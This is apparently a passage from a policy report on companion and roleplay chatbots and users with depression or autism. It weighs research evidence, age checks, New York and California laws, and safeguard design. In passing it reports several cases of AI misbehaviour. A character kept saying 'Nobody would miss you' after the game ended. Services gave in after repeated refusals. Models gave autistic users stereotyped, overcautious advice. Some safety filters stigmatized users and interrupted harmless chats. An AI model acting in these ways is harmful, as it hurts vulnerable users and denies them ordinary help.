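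Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who had a serious mental health condition, was in psychiatric treatment or had an earlier psychological diagnosis. That was a cautious choice for a first study, and no participant came to serious harm. But it meant the Comorbid Risk group consisted of people with high questionnaire scores and no diagnosis, so the results may not apply to people with diagnosed depression, who are the main concern here.

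### Do companions make people feel worse?

Larger studies have followed companion users for longer, but they measure the effect of using a companion, not of what a character says. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Overall, though, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, so heavy use alone doesn't explain the lower well-being.

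In the same study, 237 people donated their chats. Dark or risky roleplay appeared in 31% of the sessions, and suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations in which users disclosed the most. So at least some people who tell a character about such thoughts are using a product where dark stories are common. The researchers point out that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, rather than chatbot use lowering their well-being.

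*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being, which was mostly explained statistically by their spending less time with other people in person.

However, chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through chatbot use in the second survey, which also measured well-being and, for the first time, time spent with others. Somebody who lost a partner in month 10 might see fewer people, feel worse and use chatbots more by month 12, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had caused the other changes. Nearly two thirds of the participants had also dropped out. The study leaves the role of earlier mental health to future research, so it can't show whether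 people with depression fared differently.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to cause and effect using Reddit posts. They compared what 3,451 people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" wrote in the year before and the year after first posting in a Replika community. They matched these users with people who discussed ChatGPT and similar assistants, voice assistants, or neither, based on how often they posted, the words they used and how much depression, anxiety and loneliness already appeared in their writing. After joining, Replika users wrote more about other people and about grief, but also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

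Matching only controls for differences that show up in the posts. If a bereavement leads someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts, the sadder posts will coincide with Replika use even if Replika is helping. The date of a first post isn't the date of first use. Someone who finds a sympathetic community may also start writing more openly about feelings they already had.

Researchers have randomly assigned people to use an AI companion for short periods, though Yuan and colleagues argue that doing so is neither practical nor ethical. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen peer, though participants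 had first met the peer briefly in person.

A randomised study can still leave cause and effect unclear if participants decide how much to use the chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* cites a longitudinal experiment in which heavier use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonelier people may have chosen to chat for longer. Trials of therapy chatbots don't resolve this for roleplay, because those chatbots are designed to make users feel better and many roleplay characters aren't. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found that the evidence of short-term benefit was strongest for therapy chatbots, while evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness in the long term is still emerging.

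### Testing whether the match matters

The idea that a line hurts because it matches the user's opinion of themselves is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it in AI roleplay. An experiment could do so with mild remarks. Participants would first say which of 40 ordinary faults they have, such as being forgetful, untidy or slow to decide. A few days later they would play the ship game, and the captain would complain about one fault they had either admitted to or denied. They would rate their mood immediately, an hour later and the next day. After the game, half would do an absorbing puzzle and half would sit quietly, to test whether rumination prolongs the remark's effect.

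The participants should include people who have depression now, people who have recovered from it and people who have never had it. If remarks hurt only when they match something bad a participant already believes about themselves, and those remarks hurt all three groups equally, people with depression are at risk mainly because they hold so many such beliefs. A safeguard that looks for cruel words would then miss much of the danger, since an ordinary remark can match a belief too. If people with depression feel worse after every complaint, including the ones they think are false, they are more sensitive to criticism in general, and a gentler captain would help. The recovered group would show whether the risk outlasts the episode, which matters for screening users by diagnosis.

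In Hsu's study, the pleasure of being accepted faded quickly in people with depression. If the pleasure of a character's compliments fades in the same way while the hurt from its complaints lasts, even a companion that is kind nine times out of ten could leave a user with depression feeling worse.

The two-week study also needs repeating with many more people and a control group, perhaps one that plays a text adventure with no companion in it. Researchers need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With ten in each, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. People in treatment for depression should be able to take part if their clinicians agree and they have somebody to call if a session goes badly. Evidence about people in an acute crisis will have to come from studying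 conversations that have already happened, because they should not take part in the experiment.

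## Do age limits reach the people at risk?

An age limit of 18 does not protect adults with depression from harmful things a character says. Governments and companies have mostly used age to decide who gets protection, partly because age is easier to establish than mental state. An age limit works as intended only if companies can tell who is under 18 and if most of the people at risk are under 18. Age checks are getting better, but that helps only with the first condition.

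### How companies check age

The cheapest form of age assurance is declaration, in which the user types a date of birth, but it fails when users lie. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes how easy it was to sign up with a false age. Age checks can also cause problems for adults. *Age Matters* (2026) analysed 248 app reviews about age verification, and some complained that an app had miscalculated the user's age or wrongly locked the account.

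A document check requires a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that it belongs to the user. This is probably the most reliable way to establish a date of birth, but it excludes people without the right documents and links a legal name to conversations that may be very private.

Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie alone, without identifying them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, the average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that face scans in a 2025 Australian government trial estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

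An average error is a poor guide to how well software works for people close to 18, who account for most of the mistakes. The table gives a rough calculation for software that passes anyone it estimates to be 18 or over. It assumes the estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, which won't match real software exactly.

| True age | Mistake | If the average error is 3.1 years | If the average error is 1 year |
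|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Passes as an adult | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 16 | Passes as an adult | 30% | 6% |
| 17½ | Passes as an adult | 45% | 34% |
| 20 | Fails as a minor | 30% | 6% |

Better software stops nearly all 14-year-olds but still passes a third of 17½-year-olds. If a company raised the pass mark to 21, software with an average error of one year would let through only about 0.3% of 17½-year-olds. It would also stop 79% of 20-year-olds, who would then have to show a document to prove their age.

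Behavioural age prediction estimates a user's age from how they use the product. OpenAI uses this method for ChatGPT and says its signals include how long an account has existed and the times of day when it is active. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports a small test of guessing age from text. A language model judged whether Reddit posts came from someone aged 13 to 17. In an evaluation on 1,000 posts, it missed 26% of the teenage posts and wrongly flagged just under 2% of the others. On a service with 100 minors among every 1,000 users, the same rates would miss 26 minors and flag about 14 adults.

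Current systems may do much better than the test suggests, because GPT-4o-mini, the model it used, is old, and a company sees months of activity instead of one post. However, nobody had verified the posters' ages. Roleplay also makes age harder to infer. The model treated mentions of teachers, exams and parents as evidence of youth, but an adult playing a pupil at a school for wizards will mention all three, and a 15-year-old playing a detective may mention none.

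### New York's 12 unsafe features

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called it the strongest law of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It doesn't keep minors off chatbots altogether. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead prohibits 12 kinds of feature for users under 18:

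| Category | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is a human, living or feeling individual or character |
| (b) | State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority |
| (c) | Present output as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals |
| (d) | Flatter the user |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions unprompted |
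| (f) | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| (h) | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
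| (k) | Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It exempts systems for a company's internal use, as well as customer service bots and research or technical tools that can't discuss anything else, but it doesn't exempt games.

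Category (a) is the most relevant to roleplay. It forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The word "fictional" means the rule covers open pretence as well as deception. A chatbot playing the pirate captain suggests that it is a fictional human, so the law apparently forbids the role even if the captain is kind and the user knows he is invented. The captain also gives the deckhand orders, which may make him an authority figure under category (b). The law might allow a chatbot to narrate the same story without claiming to be anyone in it, depending on how the attorney general and the courts interpret the text.

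Children can follow a pretend game from about age three, so confusion about fiction is a poor justification for such a broad rule. Attachment and dependence are better justifications, and most of the list seems meant to prevent them. The list doesn't include plain cruelty, so if a chatbot speaking out of character told a minor "Nobody would miss you", the rule it most clearly broke might be the one against expressing opinions.

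Some of the prohibitions could also make it harder for a chatbot to help. If a teenager mentions suicide on Monday and only hints at it on Wednesday, category (f) would stop the chatbot from using what the teenager said on Monday. The rule has a real benefit, because it would also stop a character from bringing up last week's failed exam to hurt the user, but it makes no exception for safety. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

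### Checking every adult

The law forbids the 12 features for any user in New York until the operator has used a permitted method to establish that the user isn't a "covered minor". It defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18, but the default ban means an operator can't avoid the restriction by not asking users' ages. A company can avoid checking adults only by turning the features off for everyone, which few will do because the list includes opinions and flattery.

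Until the attorney general's detailed rules take effect, operators can rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. Operators must offer more than one way to determine age, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may use the information they collect only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

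The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business association, objected to an earlier version of the bill. The final text dropped two provisions the memo opposed, a ban on chatbots saying "I" and a right for individuals to sue. The memo also objected that universal age checks require companies to collect sensitive data about adults in order to protect children, and that objection still applies. Ambrose (2026) makes a broader case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

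Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, replied to industry critics that legislators have to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). That is a reason to act, but it doesn't address adults' privacy. The deletion rule and the alternative to identity documents do, and some adult users would probably accept them. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one companion user supported age restrictions but objected to attaching names and birth dates to accounts. Another, who worked with teenagers, said they would "find a way" past the checks.

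### When Character.AI closed its chats to minors

Character.AI went further than New York later did, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), the company first capped their chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap, and promised that they could still make videos and stories with characters. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes the company's age assurance as an in-house model combined with outside tools, such as those from the identity-checking company Persona.

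Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The buyer has promised to maintain safety standards, but the statement doesn't mention the limit on open-ended chat.

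A mistake about a user's age can also affect what happens to their data in the sale. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones. The announced terms exclude under-18 accounts and their data from the sale. But the company can exclude only the accounts it recognises as minors', so the chats of a 15-year-old who passed as an adult may still go to the buyer. New York's deletion rule wouldn't prevent this, because it covers information collected to check age, not the conversations.

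Nobody seems to have measured whether the limit reduced harm, but there is more evidence that losing access hurt users. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned before the limit took effect that some young people might harm themselves. The company answered that it had consulted experts, phased the change in and offered lists of teen forums and mental health resources. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes the ban as a much-needed intervention but reports that several users called it "absolute hell". Namvarpour and colleagues also found posts by apparently teenage users, some describing the loss of a way of coping and others refusing face checks.

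*Disrupted Companionship* analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from communities affected by 19 changes to AI companions, comparing the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately, and several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship. The results are pooled across the changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the ban on minors. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a later benefit, and people discussing a restriction that followed a suicide may use the language of suicide without feeling suicidal.

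Determined children can get round age limits, but sometimes they don't need to. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), researchers asked children about age checks on social media. Some had received repeated warnings to verify their age, but one who had given TikTok a real age "wasn't affected at all". Children could also watch TikTok and YouTube without an account.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17, instead of closing ChatGPT to them. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that OpenAI automatically moves registered users to teen accounts if its system classifies them as under 18. An adult misclassified as a minor therefore keeps access, but to a more restricted chatbot. The teen version also has to be safe for the minors who use it. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic,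 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

### Rules that depend less on age

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, protects adults as well as minors. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI, and every operator must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also protect them from sexual content and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't require operators to check every user's age, so minors who lie about their age still have the general protections but may miss the extra ones.

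SB 243 also restricts fiction less. It excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so a ship's captain who talks only about the game would still be allowed. In September 2026 California added a law that requires developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to independent audits. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the California law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour. This approach gives companies more room than New York's list does to keep harmless characters, but it relies on auditors to recognise which ones are harmful.

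Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to disability or a person's social or economic situation, as well as age. The ban applies if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

The ban could therefore protect autistic adults and adults whose depression amounts to a disability, whom an age limit doesn't protect, and they wouldn't have to pass a check first. But it covers only some of the ways roleplay can do harm. A character who persuades a lonely user to cut off their family may well distort the user's behaviour, while one whose insult leaves a user miserable all evening probably doesn't. Proving exploitation will also be harder than proving that a company skipped an age check.

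### The adults who pass

Even a perfect age check lets through every adult, including those in distress. In the two-week Australian study of roleplay users, 45 of the 102 participants (44%) belonged to one of the three profiles with raised depression, loneliness or social anxiety. If a service's adult users resembled them, a similar share would pass the check with raised distress.

The 44% is only an illustration. The participants were volunteers who already used roleplay companions, and the study excluded people with a diagnosis or in psychiatric treatment. Distressed people may have been more or less likely than others to volunteer. Even a random sample of 102 people would leave a range of about 34% to 54%. The profiles also measured distress, not sensitivity to what a character says, so the figure doesn't mean that roleplay would harm 440 people.

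Jaswant Singh Chail, Al Nowatzki and Thongbue Wongbandue, all adults, would have passed an age check too. Under New York's new law, an operator may provide any of the 12 features, including promoting suicide, to a user it has verified as an adult. Other laws still apply, including New York's 2025 act on AI companions, which requires notifications and safeguards. It is still strange to treat encouraging suicide like flattery, as something that becomes acceptable once a user turns 18.

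### One line at 18 or several

A single age limit of 18 is easy for parents to understand, regulators can enforce it, and a company only needs to know whether a user is under 18. It suits sexually explicit roleplay, which almost none of the parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' interviews would allow for minors. It suits a treasure-hunt roleplay much less well, because no research shows that 17-year-olds take what the captain character says differently from 18-year-olds.

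*Age Matters* suggests tiered access or parental approval as alternatives to a hard cutoff. For companion AI, the tiers could depend on the feature as well as the user's age. Encouraging suicide, or insisting on being human when a user sincerely asks, would be banned for all ages. Sexual roleplay would start at 18. Younger teenagers could use adventure characters with less memory and no romance, and children could use them with a parent. A 15-year-old who still has access to adventure characters may also have less reason to use an adult's face to pass an age check, though nobody has tested this.

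But each extra age cutoff adds errors. Software that struggles to tell 17½ from 18 will struggle just as much to tell 12½ from 13, and the company has to learn more about each user's age. Yu and colleagues' interviewees could not agree on an age for kissing, and there is hardly any research on 11-year-olds. The evidence for sorting features by danger is therefore better than the evidence for dividing users into narrow age bands, and two or three bands are probably as many as anyone can justify.

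Researchers could survey 17- and 18-year-olds in New York and a neighbouring state before and after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, asking about distress, harmful chatbot statements and which chatbots they use. If distress falls only among New York's 17-year-olds, the law probably helped. If those 17-year-olds report just as many harmful statements, but from chatbots that ignore the law, it has shifted the problem to where it is harder to detect.

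## Can safeguards adapt to a user without stereotyping?

An adult in distress who passes an age check is protected only by what the product does during the conversation. An adaptive safeguard can respond to a user's behaviour, such as writing about suicide, or to a personal characteristic, such as a diagnosis. Responding to behaviour carries less risk of stereotyping than responding to a diagnosis, but it produces many false alarms because few users are in crisis at any one time.

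### From signal to response

Suppose the user playing a deckhand on the pirate ship types, "The sea can have me." This might be the character's dialogue or a statement about the user's own life. An adaptive safeguard collects signals and makes a change if they are worrying enough.

Words are the most common signal. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers four companion companies between July and September 2025. Character.AI compared what users typed with a list of terms about suicide and self-harm. A list is easy to run and predictable, but it wouldn't contain the deckhand's line. Chai used software that classifies the aim of a message. It told the regulator that it deliberately avoids sentiment analysis, which rates text as positive or negative, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling".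 That reasoning is sound, since a good shipwreck story can be negative throughout, but Chai's software still has to work out whether an aim belongs to the deckhand or the user.

Time of use is a weaker signal. Character.AI notified users under 18 after an hour on the service, which requires no guess about their mood. A product could also detect that a user has switched from playing at lunchtime to playing at four in the morning, but that user may have started working nights.

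Changes in a user's messages over several days can reveal risks that a single message does not. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In deliberately difficult tests of suicide and self-harm cases, ChatGPT's performance at responding safely improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect later conversations. New York's rule on health information from earlier sessions may forbid such notes for minors.

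A user may also disclose a diagnosis. This signal is easy to read but says little about how the user is today.

The software then combines the signals and acts if the result passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects more people in crisis but interrupts more people who are fine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms.

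The most abrupt response is to leave character. When Chai's software detected an intention to self-harm, the user received a reply from a different model instead of the character, saying that the message wasn't appropriate for the service. A user who has just hinted at despair could easily feel scolded by that. Chai said the replacement model also offered resources, but eSafety lists Chai among three companies that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm.

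Another option is to soften the story. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that reads a conversation every three turns. One part checks for distress, another checks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where the conversation should go. The monitor combines their results into advice for the character, so the user sees only a kinder reply in the same voice.

Qiu and colleagues tested the monitor on two Character.AI characters, a domineering chief executive and a man possessed by a demon, with the language model GPT-4o playing patients with depression. They counted how often a patient's score on a 27-point depression questionnaire rose by at least five points. With the monitor, the rate fell from 9.4% to zero for the executive and from 4.2% to zero for the possessed man. But in an earlier round without the monitor, the rates for the same characters were 29.2%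 and 8.3%, so the results vary a lot between runs. Because the patients were simulated, the test shows that a monitor can make a character's lines gentler but doesn't show whether this helps people.

A chatbot can pause simply by suggesting a break, as ChatGPT sometimes does after long use. In a roleplay, it could write the pause into the story, for example by having a ship's captain drop anchor for the night.

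A safeguard can also offer help without changing the story. In December 2025 Anthropic described software on Claude.ai that displays a banner with helplines when it detects suicidal thoughts or fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's written protocol extends this to users worried about somebody else. The software therefore doesn't have to determine whether the character or the user is in despair, or diagnose either. An Anthropic help page explains why the banner appears, which may make it feel less like an accusation.

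Involving another person is the most intrusive response. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, who must accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT notifies the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with them directly. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert says that self-harm came up but includes no transcript.

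Companies have published some results, mostly about what their models write. OpenAI estimated that after its October 2025 update, 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. These improvements are substantial, but they don't show how users fared afterwards. The companies also set the standards themselves, and the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

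Companion companies have disclosed less. When eSafety asked how often their detection tools made mistakes, Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording some of its figures, and Chai gave only ratings of "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said it measured its tools in ways that didn't translate into an error rate.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector usually raises more false alarms than correct ones when it looks for something rare. A hypothetical service has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 (1%) are in crisis. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore correctly flags 900 people in crisis and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000 users, so only about 15% of its 5,850 alarms are correct.

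The real proportion of users in crisis could be lower. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If only 0.15% of the 100,000 users were in crisis, the same detector would find 135 of them and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 others, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right. Roleplay probably causes more false alarms, because people write despairing lines for fun. If 1% of users were in crisis but the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about 8% of its alarms would be right.

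A company can still act on alarms that are right only 15% of the time, provided that the action does little harm to the other 85%:

| Response | Cost to a user who is fine | Tolerable at 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner beside the chat | A brief distraction | Yes |
| Gentler lines for a few turns | A slightly duller scene | Yes |
| One plain question out of character | A break in the story | Yes, if it is rare |
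| Ending the story | A lost scene and a sense of punishment | Only with stronger evidence |
| Alerting a friend or relative | Embarrassment and lost privacy | Only with consent and human review |
| Locking the account or keeping a lasting label | Lost access, or different treatment for months | No |

Some users get more false alarms than others. Someone who writes tragedies may see the banner every week, and even a small interruption becomes annoying when it is nearly always wrong.

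Human review makes the alerts more accurate. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real crises and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they will approve 810 correct alerts and about 250 mistaken ones, so 77% of the alerts will be right. This is why Trusted Contact can reasonably use a response that would be unacceptable after an automatic flag alone. But strangers will read the private conversations of up to 5,850 people, and the service will miss 190 people in crisis instead of 100.

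### What happens when a user discloses autism

Using a diagnosis could make some alarms more accurate. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 users have said they have depression, and 4% of them are in crisis, compared with 0.7% of the others. Then 43% of the same detector's alarms about users who disclosed depression would be correct, compared with 11% of its alarms about everyone else. But 96% of the users who disclosed depression would not be in crisis, and 600 of the 1,000 users in crisis would not have mentioned depression.

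A diagnosis may also affect a chatbot's advice on matters unrelated to a crisis. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested this for autism. They used 12 stereotypes of autistic people: socially unskilled, introverted, difficult, dangerous, unusually high or low in intelligence, weird, obsessive, uninterested in romance, unemotional, creative, honest and mean. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable answers, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day or go home and rest. Six language models then wrote 20 variations each, for a total of 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

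To check that the dilemmas could measure responses to stereotypical traits, Wohn and colleagues first told the models that the user had the relevant trait or its opposite, such as being introverted or extroverted. This significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared the advice when the user disclosed autism with the advice when the user didn't. Each model answered each dilemma ten times in each of these four conditions, giving about 345,000 responses.

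Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations, usually making it more cautious. The models more often told autistic users to turn down social events, avoid confrontation, stick with familiar things and stay at home instead of going on a date. The shift was largest for invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when they didn't. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. The shift was smaller for confrontation, and there was little effect on dilemmas about honesty or about correcting a colleague's mistake.

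Stereotypes explain only part of this. If a model simply assumed that autistic users were introverted, disclosing autism should have changed its advice most in the dilemmas where saying "I'm introverted" changed it most. This pattern held for some traits, but each model's average correlation between the two effects was weak, from 0.01 to 0.33. The models may also have given safer advice to anyone who mentioned a diagnosis. No user in the study disclosed a different condition, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

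The other five models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. All six are now old, and current models may behave quite differently. The models had to choose one of two options, so they couldn't ask what the user wanted. None of them was playing a character, so the results are only indirect evidence about companion AI.

Wohn and colleagues then showed examples of the advice to 11 autistic American adults, aged 22 to 65, who disagreed about it. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, while another thought the advice made some sense. One "really appreciated" the caution, because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. Another objected that such advice is "keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's reasons. The reasons may have been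 valid, but models are also good at making doubtful advice sound considerate.

Most participants would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people, and only one said they wouldn't. Several preferred to describe a relevant trait instead of giving the label. A companion company that made every captain character gentler for all autistic users would please some of these people but patronise others.

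### When the safeguard is what hurts

Some companion users say that safety measures have harmed them. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* reports on interviews in November 2025 with 20 adults who had used AI companions for at least four months. One said that when ChatGPT moved a conversation into its safety system, the tone changed, a blue badge appeared at the bottom, and the user "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". OpenAI had announced a similar change that September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), saying it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

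The same user had complained to OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and said the company had not replied for over a month. They said people who raise sensitive subjects get pushed into more and more restricted conversations, and called this "digital redlining", after American lenders' former practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones.

The comparison is imperfect, because the software reacted to what the user said, not to where they lived or what condition they had. But a rule that never mentions a diagnosis can still affect one group more than others. If people with depression talk about low mood more often, a system that responds coldly whenever a user mentions low mood will do so more often with them.

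Other participants objected more to how the safeguards worked than to their existence. One described filters interrupting a harmless conversation about women's sexual health. Another preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which added a warning without changing the tone. A third supported intervention over suicide but opposed restrictions that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

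These interviews can't show how common such experiences are. The participants came from Reddit communities for people who use AI companions, so the study missed people who had quit after a bad experience. An unpleasant interruption can still help. But a user who feels punished for mentioning feelings may stop mentioning them, leaving the safeguard with less to detect.

### Designs that need no diagnosis

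One option is for a product to react only to the current conversation. It would have to keep checking throughout the chat, because in *Beyond Her* the first flagged exchange came, on average, between 13% and 46% of the way through a day's conversation. However, dark fiction sets off false alarms, and these checks may miss gradual harm. Safety summaries could catch some of that gradual harm, but they require the company to keep notes on its users.

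Letting users choose their own settings avoids much of the guesswork. *Beyond Her* suggests asking new users why they have come, then showing some of them more mentors and supportive friends and fewer high-risk characters. Sorting users this way could also stereotype them, since antagonists raised users' average mood in that study. Letting users say directly how harsh a character may be or which subjects are off limits would be better. Nomi already lets users write boundaries for their companions, and several of Wohn and colleagues' participants wanted a menu for entering their own traits. But settings take effort, and someone who chose a merciless captain while feeling well may not think to change him when they feel worse.

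A button that stops the character and brings a literal answer from the software itself would help with the problem on the pirate ship, where the chatbot repeated "Nobody would miss you" after the user had ended the game. Anyone could use it, including autistic users who want to check what a line meant. It would interrupt only the people who press it, whereas *Beyond Her* cites an argument that repeated "I am not human" reminders may create risks of their own. But a user absorbed in a quarrel with the captain may not press the button, and a plain answer may upset a user who is attached to the character.

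Limits on certain statements, such as those encouraging a user's suicide, protect everybody, including people a detector misses. They will sometimes spoil serious fiction, and they won't prevent gradual harm. They also have to work reliably. One of the companion users interviewed in November 2025 said that a service might refuse a request four times and then comply on the next retry.

A refusal can leave the user feeling worse even when the AI stays in character. In one example from *Beyond Her*, a character joked its way out of a sexual request and the user's mood rating fell from 5 to 3, though the refusal may still have been right.

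The strongest combination of safeguards is probably a short list of limits for every user and a reliable way to leave the story, with banners and gentler dialogue when the conversation becomes worrying. None of these requires a diagnosis. If a user discloses one, the chatbot could ask what they would like it to change.

### A test that changes only the identity

A company can test whether its safeguards stereotype users by changing one sentence in the user's script. It would prepare a large set of harmless ship adventures and a smaller set in which the user hints at a real crisis, then run each conversation in five versions. In one, the user discloses nothing. In each of the other four, the user adds one sentence, saying that they are autistic, have depression or are left-handed, or asking for plain answers whenever they step out of the story. The rest of the script, the captain the AI plays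 and the stored memory would stay the same. The company would count how often the captain softens, leaves character or refuses an adventure, and how often a banner appears.

The left-handed version shows how much any personal remark changes the replies. If a banner appears in 4% of the harmless adventures when the user mentions being left-handed and 12% when the user mentions depression, disclosing depression has tripled the false alarms. The crisis conversations show whether disclosure also helps the software detect more crises. A rise in detection from 80% to 95% might justify some extra banners, but not locked accounts. If the captain stops sending autistic deckhands up the mast and the software detects no additional crises, the company has stereotyped autistic users for no benefit.

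When a user says "I'm autistic" and asks for plain answers, a chatbot should answer plainly because the user asked for it. If it reacts to the diagnosis but ignores the request, it is stereotyping the user.

The test would need only about 1,900 harmless conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in banners from 4% to 6%. It wouldn't measure which changes users welcome, so autistic people and people with depression would also have to compare the replies without knowing which version each came from. If they disagree as much as Wohn and colleagues' participants did, the company should offer a setting instead of choosing for them.

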